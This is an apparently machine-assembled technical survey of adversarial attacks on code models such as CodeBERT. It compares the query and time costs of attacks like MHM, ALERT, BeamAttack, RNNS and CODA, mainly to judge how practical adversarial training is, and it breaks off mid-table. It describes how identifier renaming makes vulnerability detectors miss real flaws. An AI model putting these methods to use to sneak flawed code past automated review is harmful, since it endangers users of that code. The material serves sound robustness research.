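# The computing cost of adversarial attacks on code models, and how it limits adversarial training

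## Code models, adversarial examples and the units of attack cost

A code model is a neural network that takes source code as input and predicts something about it, such as a suitable name for a function or whether the function contains a security flaw. Edits that don't change a program's behaviour, such as renaming a variable, can make the model give a wrong answer. A program edited in this way is an adversarial example, and a procedure for finding one is an adversarial attack. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers train the model on adversarial examples so that it learns to resist them. They have to generate these examples for every program in the training set, often repeatedly, because the model changes as it learns. The amount of computation each attack needs therefore limits how much data, how many kinds of edit and how large a model they can use in adversarial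 training.

### Three tasks and one renamed variable

Most of the research uses a handful of tasks. In method naming, the model predicts a function's name from its body. *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues, 2020) uses this task and scores predictions by F1, which combines precision and recall. In vulnerability detection, the model predicts whether a function contains a security flaw. One common dataset for this task holds 27,318 functions from the open-source C projects FFmpeg and Qemu. In clone detection, the model predicts whether two pieces of code do the same thing.

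Many of these studies use CodeBERT, a model first trained on a large collection of code and English text. In *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) trained it further for particular tasks. Before any attack, its accuracy was 96.97% on clone detection but only 63.76% on vulnerability detection.

The same study gives a very short example from vulnerability detection. CodeBERT classifies the upper function correctly and the lower one wrongly:

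```c
/* original: correct prediction */
static int buffer_empty(Buffer *buffer)
{
    return buffer->offset == 0;
}

/* after renaming: wrong prediction */
static int buffer_empty(Buffer *queue)
{
    return queue->offset == 0;
}
```

The two functions behave identically, and a programmer could plausibly have chosen the name "queue". The model's confidence doesn't reveal the error either. In *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019) took a Java sorting method that the model code2vec named "sort" with a probability of 98.54%. When they renamed one variable from "array" to "ttypes", code2vec predicted "contains" with a probability of 99.97%. *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2026) includes an example with a clearer security risk. CodeBERT correctly flags a C function that may return a pointer to memory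 it has already freed, but renaming two parameters changes its answer from "Yes" to "No", even though the defect remains.

### Terms

A semantics-preserving transformation changes a program's text but not its behaviour. Attacks most often use identifier substitution, which renames a variable, parameter or function consistently throughout the program. Other transformations insert code that never runs, wrap the body in an error handler, or add a print statement, which researchers count as harmless even though it adds output. Du, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code*, require an adversarial example to mislead the model, obey the syntax of the programming language, and do exactly what the original program did.

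An attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, and untargeted if any wrong answer will do. Adversarial training needs only the untargeted kind. In a white-box setting, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute derivatives. In a black-box setting, the attacker sees only the outputs, usually a label and a confidence score. A query, or forward pass, is one run of the attacked model on one input.

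The attack success rate is the share of attacked programs for which the attack finds an adversarial example. Yang and colleagues write it as

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{|\{x \in X : M(x') \neq M(x)\}|}{|X|}$$

where $M$ is the model, $x'$ is the program that the attack returns for $x$, and $X$ contains only programs that have a local variable and that the model classifies correctly. The denominator thus leaves out everything the model already gets wrong. With 63.76% accuracy on 2,732 test functions, CodeBERT offers an attacker about 1,740 functions at most. Where the output is free text, researchers need another criterion. For code summarisation, in which the model describes a function in English, Du and colleagues count a success only when the description's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference text, falls to zero. Ramakrishnan and colleagues report the drop in F1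 instead. Success rates from different tasks are not directly comparable.

### Why the methods used on images do not carry over

Adversarial attacks became well known through image classifiers, where the mathematics is convenient because an image is a grid of numbers. The attacker computes the gradient, the direction in which small changes to those numbers raise the model's loss (a measure of how wrong its answer is), and moves every pixel slightly in that direction. One widely used method does this in a single step of fixed size. The altered image looks the same to a person, and the step size defines which changes are allowed.

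A code model receives each name in a program as an integer, which it uses to look up a row in a table of vectors. No name exists between row 412 and row 413, and the names in neighbouring rows may be unrelated. Yefet and colleagues point out that the derivative of the loss with respect to such an integer is zero almost everywhere, so it doesn't show an attacker how to change the name, and gradient attacks on code have to work around this. Readers can also see any edit to source code, however small. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore permit changes that preserve what the program does, whereas image researchers limit the size of the change. This condition is strict because, as Han and colleagues illustrate, arbitrary changes to a program's tokens soon produce something that does not compile. Attacks on code therefore typically change only names that the programmer chose, or use rewrites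 already known to be safe.

The restriction makes attacks slower. The 2020 paper *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization* contrasts the fast methods available for images with a tree search over code transformations that took minutes to produce one adversarial example.

### The attack inside adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss on the training programs. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss after someone has changed each program in the most harmful permissible way. Ramakrishnan and colleagues adapted this objective from work on images:

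$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\,\max_{q\in Q^{k}} L(w,\,q(x),\,y)\right]$$

Here $w$ is the model's weights, $x$ is a program drawn from the data $D$, $y$ is the correct answer and $L$ is the loss. The set $Q^{k}$ contains every sequence of $k$ allowed transformations, together with the names or strings they insert. The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches this set for the sequence that gives the current model the highest loss. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the resulting programs.

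Nobody solves the inner problem exactly. Ramakrishnan and colleagues prove that it is PSPACE-hard in general, and they class the corresponding problem for images as NP-complete, which computer scientists believe is easier. A practical attack finds a harmful change but not necessarily the worst one, so the loss it finds is a lower bound on the true maximum. A developer who trains against a weak attack is therefore minimising an underestimate of that maximum. *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization* states the usual view that a stronger attack typically leads to a better model, and adds that the number of examples needed grows with the number of training steps. Even at one minute per example, a single pass over 150,000 programs, the size of Ramakrishnan and colleagues' training sets, would take one machine 104 days.

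### Counting the cost

Three kinds of work make up the cost of an attack:

$$C = n_T c_T + n_F c_F + n_B c_B$$

The first term is the number of program transformations times the computation each one takes. Each transformation typically involves parsing the text into a tree, changing the tree and converting the result into the model's input format, all on an ordinary processor. The second term covers forward passes, and the third covers backward passes, which compute derivatives by working back from the loss through the network's layers. A search attack, which tries candidate names and keeps the harmful ones, needs many forward passes (a large $n_F$) and no backward passes. A gradient attack needs both kinds of pass but far fewer of them. A fixed-rule attack, which picks names from statistics or at random, runs the model only to check the result.

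The forward equivalent is a common unit for forward and backward passes. It counts a forward pass as 1 and a forward plus a backward pass as about 3, so an attack with $n_F$ forward passes and $n_B$ backward passes takes about $n_F + 2n_B$ forward equivalents of model computation. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of the Earth's surface, sets out the arithmetic behind this factor for a single layer. In a linear layer with $n$ weights, the forward pass multiplies every weight by an input value and adds up the products, which takes $2n$ operations per token. The backward pass performs two more products of the same size. One gives the derivative with respect to the layer's input, which the layer below needs, and the other gives the derivative with respect to the weights. The total is $6n$ operations, three times as many as the forward pass alone. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*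 (2020) uses the same ratio for a whole transformer, such as CodeBERT.

For an attack, 3 forward equivalents is slightly too high. The attacker holds the weights constant and doesn't need their derivatives, so a linear layer takes only $4n$ operations, or 2 forward equivalents. According to *Partial Parameter Updates for Efficient Distributed Training* (2025), freezing weights removes the weight derivatives, but the core attention products involve no weights and still need their full backward computation. The figure for a transformer is therefore between 2 and 3, if the software actually skips the weight derivatives. Using 3 overstates the computation a gradient attack needs, but the difference hardly matters when comparing it with a search that makes hundreds of queries.

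### Computation is not the same as time, memory or access

Two attacks with the same number of forward equivalents can take very different amounts of time. Du and colleagues recorded queries and running time for five attacks on three models, CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART. An attack that rewrites coding style averaged 446 queries and 14.72 minutes, while a search over random names averaged 1,614 queries and 4.39 minutes. Query counts alone would therefore rank these two attacks in the wrong order by running time. The difference comes largely from the $n_T c_T$ term, since the style attack spends much of its time transforming programs.

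Transforming the programs can also add very little to an attack's computing time. Ramakrishnan and colleagues made ten transformed versions of each of 20,000 test programs and used them to attack code2seq, a method-naming model. The transformations took 10 minutes, the gradient attack 120 and the final evaluation of the model 60, so transformation accounted for about 5% of the total. The gradient attack ran one forward and one backward pass per version and took twice as long as the evaluation, which needs no backward pass. This is roughly the ratio expected from counting in forward equivalents, though both timings include overheads that the unit leaves out.

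Elapsed time also depends on how many processors share the work. The same group kept its largest evaluations under 24 hours by using four V100 graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many multiplications in parallel. That is up to 96 GPU-hours, and adding a fifth GPU would have shortened the elapsed time without reducing the total computation.

Memory sets a separate limit, because the software must keep intermediate results from the forward pass for use in the backward pass. *Vulnerable Code Search* (2026), which attacks models that match search queries to code, reports time and GPU memory separately. On a 48 GB GPU, its experiments used batches of 10 query-code pairs for the CodeT5+ model and 4 for OASIS. Larger batches hardly changed the running time, so more memory would not have made the experiments much faster.

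Access to the model matters a great deal to an outside attacker, but much less in adversarial training. Yang and colleagues note that remote services often restrict how frequently a user may query them and seldom expose their weights. Han and colleagues list the need for full access to the model's parameters as a drawback of adversarial training, but a developer who trains a model already has this access and can use a white-box attack.

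An attack's hardware needs depend on whether it runs the model to choose a name, so the common distinction between slow search attacks and gradient attacks that need a GPU is too simple. *STRATA* (Springer, Reinstadler and O'Reilly, 2020) comes close to making that distinction when it says that extensive searches inherently take a lot of computing and that gradient-based optimisation "oftentimes" requires a GPU. But every search query runs the whole neural network, with the same matrix products as the forward half of a gradient step. Du and colleagues needed more than 100 million queries for their comparison, and work on that scale normally goes to GPUs too. Gradient attacks can also run without a GPU, and *STRATA* reports that one took multiple hours on a 24-core machine.

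### An example function

In a typical example, a function has 8 identifiers that an attacker may rename, each with 30 candidate names, and the model has a vocabulary of 15,000 tokens. Yang et al. and Du et al. both allowed 30 candidates per identifier, and Ramakrishnan et al. used an input vocabulary of 15,000.

If the attacker replaces all eight names at once, there are $30^8$ possible combinations, about $6.6 \times 10^{11}$, including those that give two variables the same name. At 1,000 queries a second, an exhaustive search of this one function would take almost 21 years. With the entire vocabulary as candidates, there are $15{,}000^8$ combinations, or about $2.6 \times 10^{33}$. An attacker who goes through the identifiers one at a time and tries each candidate once needs only $8 \times 30 = 240$ queries, but may miss replacements that work only in combination. Du and colleagues measured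 a similar average, 247.65 queries, for a simple search of this kind against CodeBERT on clone detection.

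## Search attacks and what they cost

A search attack typically makes a few hundred or a few thousand queries to look for harmful names, rather than trying all $30^8$ combinations in the example function. In 2023, Du and colleagues ran five search attacks on the same models and programs, so we can compare the algorithms and how much computation each one used.

### MHM: sampling names at random

The oldest of the five is the Metropolis-Hastings Modifier (MHM), which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models*, adapted from a statistical method for drawing samples from a probability distribution. In their distribution, a program is more probable the less confidence the model has in the correct answer. Each iteration has three steps:

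1. Choose one of the program's identifiers at random.
2. Choose a new name at random from the vocabulary, leaving out names that the program already uses.
3. Rename the identifier, run the model on the result, and accept or reject the change.

The probability of accepting the change is

$$\alpha = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{1 - M(x')_y}{1 - M(x)_y}\right\}$$

where $x$ is the current program, $x'$ is the program after the renaming, and $M(x)_y$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer $y$. The general form of the rule also includes the probability of proposing the change and of proposing its reversal. Zhang and colleagues draw names uniformly and treat these two probabilities as equal, so they cancel.

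Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.90. A new name that lowers this to 0.80 raises the probability of a wrong answer from 0.10 to 0.20, a ratio of 2, and MHM always accepts it. A name that raises the probability of the correct answer to 0.95 gives a ratio of 0.05/0.10 = 0.5, and MHM accepts it half the time. Sometimes accepting a worse name lets the search move on from a point where no single renaming helps.

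Zhang and colleagues tested MHM on classifiers that identify which of 104 programming problems a C or C++ program solves. They attacked 1,000 programs per classifier. MHM succeeded on 71.3% against an LSTM, a network that reads the program token by token, and on 92.1% against ASTNN, which reads its syntax tree. They also ran a genetic attack designed for English text against the LSTM. It changed the classifier's answer for 92.5% of the programs, but only 11.1% of the altered programs were valid code. It took several days, whereas MHM took several hours.

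MHM does not stop on its own if it fails, so the user has to set a limit. Yang and colleagues chose 100 iterations after a trial on 5% of their vulnerability-detection test data. In that trial, MHM found more than 95% of its adversarial examples before reaching 100 iterations. Du and colleagues used the same limit. With 30 candidate names per iteration, attacking the example function takes at most 100 × 30 = 3,000 queries.

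This figure assumes that MHM runs the model on all 30 candidates in every iteration. Zhang and colleagues' published pseudocode runs it on only one, which would take about 100 queries over 100 iterations. The version in later comparisons must have worked differently, because Du and colleagues measured averages of up to 2,497 queries per program.

### WIR-Random and ACCENT: one pass through the identifiers

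MHM may spend many iterations on identifiers that hardly affect the model's answer. Zeng, Tan and colleagues (2022) built an attack called WIR-Random (WIR stands for "word importance rank") that first ranks the identifiers by their effect. To rank them, it replaces one identifier at a time with the placeholder "UNK" ("unknown") and records how much the model's output changes. It then takes the identifiers in order, starting with the one that caused the largest change, tries a set of random names for each and keeps the most harmful one. It stops as soon as the model gives a wrong answer.

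For the example function, the attack needs at most 248 queries, 8 for ranking and 240 to test every candidate once. This is about a twelfth of MHM's limit. The attack never revises a replacement name once it is chosen, so it can miss names that work only in combination.

Ranking the identifiers seems to contribute little. Zeng and colleagues compared WIR-Random with an otherwise similar attack that takes the identifiers in random order. On vulnerability detection, CodeBERT's accuracy was 63.68% before any attack, 22.71% under the random-order attack and 21.30% under WIR-Random. The two attacks averaged 130 and 129 queries over the eight models in the study, so the ranking saved almost no queries. The researchers suggest that order matters less in code than in English because a program has fewer places to make a change.

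Trying more names per identifier helped more. With a larger set of names, the random-order attack cut CodeBERT's accuracy to 13.94%, but its average rose to 583 queries. The first 130 queries removed about 41 percentage points of accuracy, and the next 450 or so removed only 9 more. A genetic search restricted to synonyms used even more queries, 926 on average, and left CodeBERT at 29.63%. A large query budget is evidently of limited use if the candidate names are too similar to the original.

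ACCENT, a 2022 attack designed for code summarisation, also goes through the identifiers once. Its candidates are the names closest to the original by cosine distance, which measures the angle between the vectors that represent two names. The attack then picks the identifier and candidate that change the model's score the most. ACCENT originally limited how many identifiers it could replace, but Du and colleagues removed this limit to make the comparison fairer. Testing each candidate once in the example function would again take 240 queries.

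### ALERT: a greedy search followed by a genetic one

ALERT, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2022, tries to find names that a programmer might have written. It hides each occurrence of an identifier and has CodeBERT or a related pre-trained model predict what belongs there, which gives 60 candidates per occurrence with the published settings. ALERT ranks the candidates by how similar their vectors are to the original name's vector in the same context, and keeps the top 30.

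ALERT's greedy stage resembles WIR-Random but ranks identifiers differently. It replaces each occurrence of an identifier separately and adds up the drops in the model's confidence, so a variable that appears many times can rank highly even if no single occurrence matters much. Ranking takes one query per occurrence. If each of the eight identifiers in the example function appears four times, ranking takes 32 queries instead of 8, and the greedy stage takes at most 32 + 240 = 272 queries.

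If the greedy stage fails, ALERT starts a genetic search, which treats a complete set of renamings as one individual in a population. The initial population has one individual per identifier. Each of them renames only that identifier, using the best name from the greedy stage, and leaves the others alone. ALERT then produces 64 new individuals per round in two ways:

- **Crossover**, with a probability of 0.7, cuts two lists of renamings at the same point and joins the start of one to the end of the other. If one individual renames "buffer" to "queue" and another renames "size" to "limit", their offspring may contain both changes.
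- **Mutation**, with a probability of 0.3, gives one identifier a random name from its candidates.

The search runs the model on every new individual and keeps those that most reduce the model's confidence in the correct answer. The population size stays constant. Unlike the greedy stage, the genetic search can reverse an early choice and test names in combination.

The number of rounds is five times the number of identifiers or ten, whichever is larger. For the example function, this allows 40 rounds of 64 queries, or 2,560 queries in total. The greedy stage brings the worst case to about 2,830, close to MHM's 3,000 and more than eleven times WIR-Random's 248.

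Yang and colleagues also reported results for the greedy stage alone. Adding the genetic search raised the average success rate on CodeBERT from 34.30% to 39.06% across vulnerability detection, clone detection and authorship attribution (identifying who wrote a program). On GraphCodeBERT, a related model that also uses information about how data moves between variables, the average rose from 42.17% to 48.79%. The largest gain was on authorship attribution with GraphCodeBERT, from 46.79% to 61.47%, but that test set has only 132 files, so the difference is about 16 programs.

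The genetic search produced these gains but nearly tripled the number of queries. The greedy stage alone used 82.57% fewer queries than a version of MHM restricted to ALERT's candidates, while the complete attack used 49.62% fewer. Averaged over the two models, each additional success required roughly a dozen times as many queries as a success in the greedy stage.

ALERT's query counts also exclude the computation used to generate candidates. The published procedure uses the pre-trained model to compute a vector for each candidate in its context. For the example function, with 32 occurrences and 60 candidates for each, that would mean 1,920 more runs of a model the size of CodeBERT. These runs don't count as queries because they don't involve the attacked model. Since they don't depend on its weights either, a developer could generate the candidates once and reuse them throughout training.

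### Random style transformation

The fifth attack rewrites code without changing the names in it. Du and colleagues built it from transformations shared by several earlier attacks. It can add a log statement, an error handler or dead code, convert between "for" and "while" loops, and replace a "switch" statement with "if" statements. It can also swap two independent statements, reorder a condition, or invert a Boolean variable and adjust the rest of the program to match.

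The attack randomly generates up to 500 transformed versions of a program and runs the model on them. It doesn't use the model's confidence scores to guide later attempts. Du and colleagues chose the limit of 500 to keep the computation manageable. An attacker could instead try every sequence of transformations, but the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length.

### The five attacks compared

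Du and colleagues attacked CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART on clone detection, vulnerability detection and code summarisation. They started with 4,000 programs, or pairs of programs, per task, then left out those the model already got wrong and, for the renaming attacks, those without identifiers. The success rates, queries and minutes below are their averages over the nine combinations of model and task. The last two columns divide the queries and minutes by the success rate.

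| Attack | Success rate | Queries | Minutes | Queries per success | Minutes per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | 57.83% | 1,614 | 4.39 | about 2,790 | 7.6 |
| WIR-Random | 38.77% | 213 | 0.52 | about 550 | 1.3 |
| ACCENT | 36.40% | 160 | 2.75 | about 440 | 7.6 |
| ALERT | 20.32% | 1,946 | 4.31 | about 9,580 | 21 |
| Style transformation | 12.12% | 446 | 14.72 | about 3,680 | 121 |

The paper doesn't state outright that the minutes are per attacked program, but the query counts support this reading. MHM made 1,614 queries in 4.39 minutes, or about 6 a second, while WIR-Random and ALERT made about 7 and 7.5 a second. If the 4.39 minutes had covered all 4,000 programs in a task, MHM would have made more than 24,000 queries a second. If the times are per program, attacking the study's 150,000 or so programs one after another would have taken around 13,000 hours, so the group probably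 ran many of the attacks in parallel.

WIR-Random is the fastest attack by a wide margin. MHM finds adversarial examples for about 50% more programs, but takes more than eight times as long per program. ACCENT needs the fewest queries, yet takes five times as long as WIR-Random. Du and colleagues don't explain why, but finding the nearest names for every identifier may account for some of the difference.

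The figures per success are ratios of averages and can hide large differences between tasks. Style transformation fooled CodeBERT on only 0.42% of the clone-detection pairs, which works out to almost 119,000 queries per success. On vulnerability detection, it succeeded on 21.97% of the programs, with about 1,800 queries per success. Du and colleagues suspect that clone detectors resist this attack because their training data already contains pairs with these same style differences.

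Computing cost per successful attack also makes failed attacks look more wasteful than they are in adversarial training, because a failed attack can still supply a training example, though a weaker one. When ALERT failed on a training program, Yang and colleagues used the altered version that had lowered the model's confidence the most.

Du and colleagues conclude that attacks with higher success rates generally need more queries. This is true of MHM, but the five averages don't show a general pattern. ALERT and style transformation used more queries than WIR-Random and ACCENT but succeeded less often. The choice of candidates seems to matter at least as much as the number of queries, which agrees with Zeng and colleagues' findings.

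Style transformation is slow mostly because it has to rewrite programs. At WIR-Random's speed, its 446 queries would take just over a minute, which leaves more than 13 of the 14.72 minutes for parsing and rewriting. By this estimate, $n_T c_T$ makes up more than 90% of the total in the cost formula.

Code can be rewritten much faster than this. Ramakrishnan and colleagues made 200,000 transformed programs in 10 minutes for their 2020 evaluation, while the style attack made about 450 in 13 or 14 minutes. The two groups used different transformations and probably different numbers of processors, but a gap of several hundred times suggests that much of the delay comes from the style attack's software rather than from style transformation itself.

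### Failed attacks cost the most

An attack stops as soon as the model gives a wrong answer. If the model never does, the attack continues until it has used up its allowed iterations or candidates, so failed attacks account for most of the computation.

The style attack shows this clearly because it has a known limit of 500 queries per program. If every failed attack used all 500, failures would account for about 390 of the average 397 queries per program on CodeBERT's vulnerability detector. The remaining 7 queries, spread over the 21.97% of attacks that succeeded, come to about 33 per success. The same calculation gives roughly 40 to 80 queries per success for the other eight combinations of model and task, so successful attacks usually finish well before the limit.

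The pattern for MHM is similar but less extreme. On clone detection with CodeBERT, it succeeded on 47.13% of the pairs and averaged 1,884 queries per pair. If each failure took the full 3,000 queries, failures account for 84% of all queries, and successes averaged about 630 queries each.

This also explains why attacks on code summarisation needed the fewest queries. The five attacks averaged a 52.25% success rate and 366 queries on summarisation, compared with 22.62% and 1,182 queries on vulnerability detection. MHM succeeded on 93.80% of programs when attacking CodeBERT's summaries, with an average of 395 queries.

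During adversarial training, a search attack needs more computation as the model learns to resist it, because more searches fail and failed searches run to their limit. A developer who estimates the computation from attacks on the model before adversarial training will therefore tend to underestimate it.

### More identifiers mean more queries

Du and colleagues found that both queries and running time rose with the number of identifiers on all three tasks. For WIR-Random, the reason is simple arithmetic. With $m$ identifiers and 30 candidates for each, the worst case is

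$$m + 30m = 31m$$

so 16 identifiers take up to 496 queries instead of 248. ALERT's limit rises much faster. The greedy stage adds 30 queries per identifier plus one for each occurrence, and the genetic search adds 5 rounds of 64 queries, or 320. A function with 16 identifiers could therefore take more than 5,600 queries. MHM's limit of 3,000 doesn't depend on the number of identifiers, so for long functions ALERT can cost more than MHM even in the worst case.

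Each candidate name adds computation because the attack has to run the model to find out how harmful the name is. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search*, identify this as the main weakness of both MHM and ALERT, and propose predicting which names are worth testing. Longer functions take more computation to attack, but Du and colleagues also found that success rates generally rose with the number of identifiers, since each one is another opportunity to mislead the model.

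### What ALERT's extra queries buy

In Du and colleagues' averages, ALERT needs the most queries and has the second-lowest success rate, but it also solves a harder problem. MHM may rename "buffer" to "qmp_async_cmd_handler", while ALERT has to find a natural name such as "queue". Yang and colleagues argue that developers would reject MHM's name in code review. They cite a study of Eclipse and Mozilla in which 21.7% of patches were rejected for bad names or for breaking coding conventions.

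In the ALERT paper's test of whether people notice the difference, four experienced programmers rated altered versions of 100 short C functions from 1 to 5. ALERT's names averaged 3.95. The paper gives two averages for MHM, 2.18 and 1.86, both far lower. In the comparison by Du and colleagues, which used automated measures instead of human judges, ALERT's programs also stayed closest to the originals on three of four measures.

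ALERT's names are natural because of its candidate list, not its search. When Yang and colleagues restricted MHM to the same list, the programmers rated its names only slightly lower than ALERT's. The restriction lowers the attack's success rate, and ALERT's search recovers some of that loss. On clone detection with CodeBERT, MHM succeeded on 47.13% of the pairs in the 2023 comparison, where it could use arbitrary names, but on only 20.05% in the 2022 study, where it had to use ALERT's. ALERT reached 27.79% in the 2022 test, and over the whole study it needed about half as many queries as the restricted MHM. The two studies therefore rank the attacks in opposite orders largely because they gave MHM different names to choose from.

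However, comparisons between the two studies are only approximate. Du and colleagues used the same clone-detection data and reported the same ALERT settings, but measured a success rate of 14.48% on CodeBERT, about half the earlier figure. They don't explain the difference. Their own search, BeamAttack, chooses from the same kind of natural names as ALERT but uses somewhat fewer queries on average.

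How much natural names matter depends on the attack's purpose. An outsider who wants vulnerable code to pass human review may need them. A developer generating training examples has no reviewer to convince, but wants the examples to resemble programs the model will be used on. Du and colleagues suggest that MHM may succeed so often because its names are unlike anything in the model's training data. If so, some of its adversarial examples show only that the model handles very strange names badly, and training on them may do less to improve the model's behaviour on ordinary code.

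## Ways to cut the number of queries in a search

MHM and ALERT can find names that work only in combination, which a single pass through the identifiers misses, but they need far more queries. Between 2023 and 2026, several groups looked for ways to search widely with fewer queries. Each group used its own programs, models and settings, so the savings are comparable only within a study. For example, ALERT, the usual baseline, averaged 1,920 queries per program in one study and about 1,020 in another.

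The simplest way to take combinations into account is a greedy search that re-evaluates every remaining identifier after each renaming. In the example function, the first round tries 30 names for each of the eight identifiers and adopts the most harmful one. The second round does the same for the other seven identifiers in the altered program, and so on. If the attack fails, the total is

$$30 \times (8 + 7 + \dots + 1) = 1{,}080 \text{ queries}$$

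or 4.5 times the 240 queries of a single pass. The total grows roughly with the square of the number of identifiers, so a function with 16 of them could take 4,080 queries.

### Starting with the most sensitive statements

BeamAttack reduces the number of queries by dividing the identifiers into groups. Du and colleagues first measured where renaming is most effective. They ran MHM against CodeBERT with at most three renamings, all in one kind of statement. On clone detection, the success rate was 26.05% for identifiers in "for" statements and 11.26% for those in "return" statements. On vulnerability detection, the highest rate was 21.07%, for identifiers in "if" statements. On code summarisation, renaming the function and its parameters succeeded in 88.81% of cases, probably because a function's name often summarises what it does.

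BeamAttack starts with the group of identifiers that is most sensitive for the task. Within each group it runs a beam search, which keeps several partly renamed programs instead of one. In every round, it tries 30 names for each identifier it hasn't yet renamed in each program, and keeps the most harmful results. The beam holds two programs for clone detection, three for vulnerability detection and five for summarisation. Less sensitive groups get fewer rounds. A final pass revisits the renamed identifiers, since a name that the search rejected early may work once the other identifiers have changed.

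If the example function's eight identifiers form two groups of four, a greedy search within each group takes at most 2 × 30 × (4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 600 queries instead of 1,080. But with a beam of two programs, most rounds take twice as many queries, so the total is 1,080 again if both groups get all their rounds, even before the final pass. BeamAttack therefore uses most of the queries saved by grouping for a wider search.

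Du and colleagues compared BeamAttack with ALERT on 18 combinations of model, task and dataset. BeamAttack averaged 1,690 queries, only 12% fewer than ALERT, but had a higher success rate in all 18 cases. The relative improvement averaged about 21%.

Attacks that made fewer queries weren't always faster. On vulnerability detection with CodeBERT, BeamAttack made 28% fewer queries than ALERT but took 2.94 minutes per program, compared with ALERT's 2.02. One likely reason is that BeamAttack generates new candidate names whenever the surrounding names change, which means running a pre-trained model, and those runs aren't counted as queries.

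A later comparison also casts doubt on BeamAttack's higher success rate. In *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran the published code for both attacks. Against CodeGPT, BeamAttack succeeded on 9.62% of clone-detection pairs and ALERT on 12.49%. On summarisation, BeamAttack's success rate was 29.37% and ALERT's was 39.91%.

### Predicting which names are worth testing

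BeamAttack changes the order of the search but still tests all 30 candidates for an identifier. RNNS (Representation Nearest Neighbor Search), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the results of earlier tests to choose which names to test next. It draws them from a large collection of real variable names and represents each one as a vector.

RNNS first replaces each identifier with 16 short, fixed names and measures how much the model's probabilities vary. It starts with the identifier that causes the most variation. For that identifier, it then tests the 60 allowed names whose vectors are closest to a "seed" vector:

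$$e_{\text{seed}} = E(\text{current}) + \Delta, \qquad \Delta \leftarrow 0.8\,\Delta + 0.2\,\big[E(\text{current}) - E(\text{previous})\big]$$

Here $E$ turns a name into a vector, "current" is the most harmful name so far, and "previous" is the one it replaced. The term $\Delta$ is a running average of the steps that lowered the model's confidence, and starts at zero. If replacing "buffer" with "queue" lowered the model's confidence, RNNS searches a little further in the same direction in the next round. It runs up to six rounds per identifier.

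RNNS chooses names without querying the model, but it needs queries to test them. In the worst case, the example function takes 8 × (16 + 6 × 60) = 3,008 queries, almost the same as MHM's 3,000. RNNS can therefore save queries only by succeeding earlier or more often.

Zhang and colleagues compared three attacks, RNNS, MHM and ALERT, on 18 models made by training CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 for six tasks. On average, RNNS succeeded on 68% of programs with 734 queries, MHM on 53% with 790, and ALERT on 50% with 1,021. RNNS therefore used roughly half as many queries per success as ALERT. The paper concludes that RNNS is more effective and efficient "in all cases", but its own results show that RNNS needed the fewest queries on only 8 of the 18 models.

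Loosening the restrictions on names can also reduce the number of queries. RNNS normally accepts only names that resemble the original in meaning and length. When Zhang and colleagues removed these limits, the success rate rose on all 18 models and the number of queries fell on 15. On authorship attribution with CodeBERT, the average number of queries fell from 1,030 to 448, while the success rate rose from 73.39% to 91.74%.

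### Borrowing changes from similar programs

CODA (Code Difference Guided Attacking) takes its candidates from programs that the model already assigns to a different class. Tian, Chen and Jin (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Models of Code via Code Difference Reduction*, reasoned that making a program look more like these references, without changing its behaviour, should push the model towards their class. The attack has three stages:

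1. **Choose the references.** CODA finds the model's second most likely answer for the program and samples 256 correctly classified training programs from that class. It keeps the 64 most similar to the target, ignoring identifier names.
2. **Change the structure.** It has 20 rules for rewriting loops, branches, calculations and constants. The more common a form is among the references, the more likely CODA is to introduce it. It generates 64 versions in this way and keeps the one most similar to the references.
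3. **Rename the identifiers.** It replaces names in the program with names from the references, most similar pairs first, and runs the attacked model after each change to see whether the answer is now wrong.

In one example, the target was a sorting function and the reference checked whether a number is a palindrome. CODA changed the target's "for" loops to "while" loops and renamed "a" and "n" to "t" and "len" to match the reference. The model then classified the sorting function as a palindrome check with 90.88% confidence.

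CODA needs few queries because it doesn't use the attacked model to compare candidates. In Tian and colleagues' tests on five classification tasks, it made 78.58% fewer queries than ALERT on CodeBERT and 75.31% fewer on GraphCodeBERT. The whole experiment took 39.59 hours with CODA and 198.89 hours with ALERT, so running time fell by about as much as the number of queries. The success rate also rose, from 38.48% to 73.04% on CodeBERT and from 46.69% to 73.62% on GraphCodeBERT.

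CODA still has to run CodeBERT to measure similarity, but a developer could encode the training programs once and reuse the results. CODA also needs the model's training data, which a developer doing adversarial training already has. It can't attack a model that writes summaries, because it requires class labels.

The saving also depends on the task. When Duan and colleagues tested CODA on clone detection, it was among the attacks that needed the fewest queries. On vulnerability detection, it needed more queries than ALERT but succeeded more often.

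### Stopping the model halfway

*Cost-Effective Adversarial Attacks Against Code LLM With Model Attention* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents ADVSEL, an add-on for existing search attacks designed to discard weak candidates before the model has finished processing them. The original attack proposes candidates as usual. ADVSEL runs each one through the first half of the model's layers, for example the first 6 of CodeBERT's 12, and then ranks the candidates in two ways.

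The first ranking measures how far a renaming shifts the model's attention, the weights that determine how strongly it draws on each token. Sun and colleagues found that successful renamings usually shift attention more than failed ones. But a large shift can also make the model more confident in the correct answer. The second ranking therefore favours candidates that lower the probability of the correct answer. It uses a small classifier trained to predict the answer from the model's halfway state. ADVSEL combines the two rankings and runs only the better half of the candidates through the remaining layers.

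Sun and colleagues added ADVSEL to three attacks and tested them on five models and four tasks. The average changes were:

| Attack | Queries | Running time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
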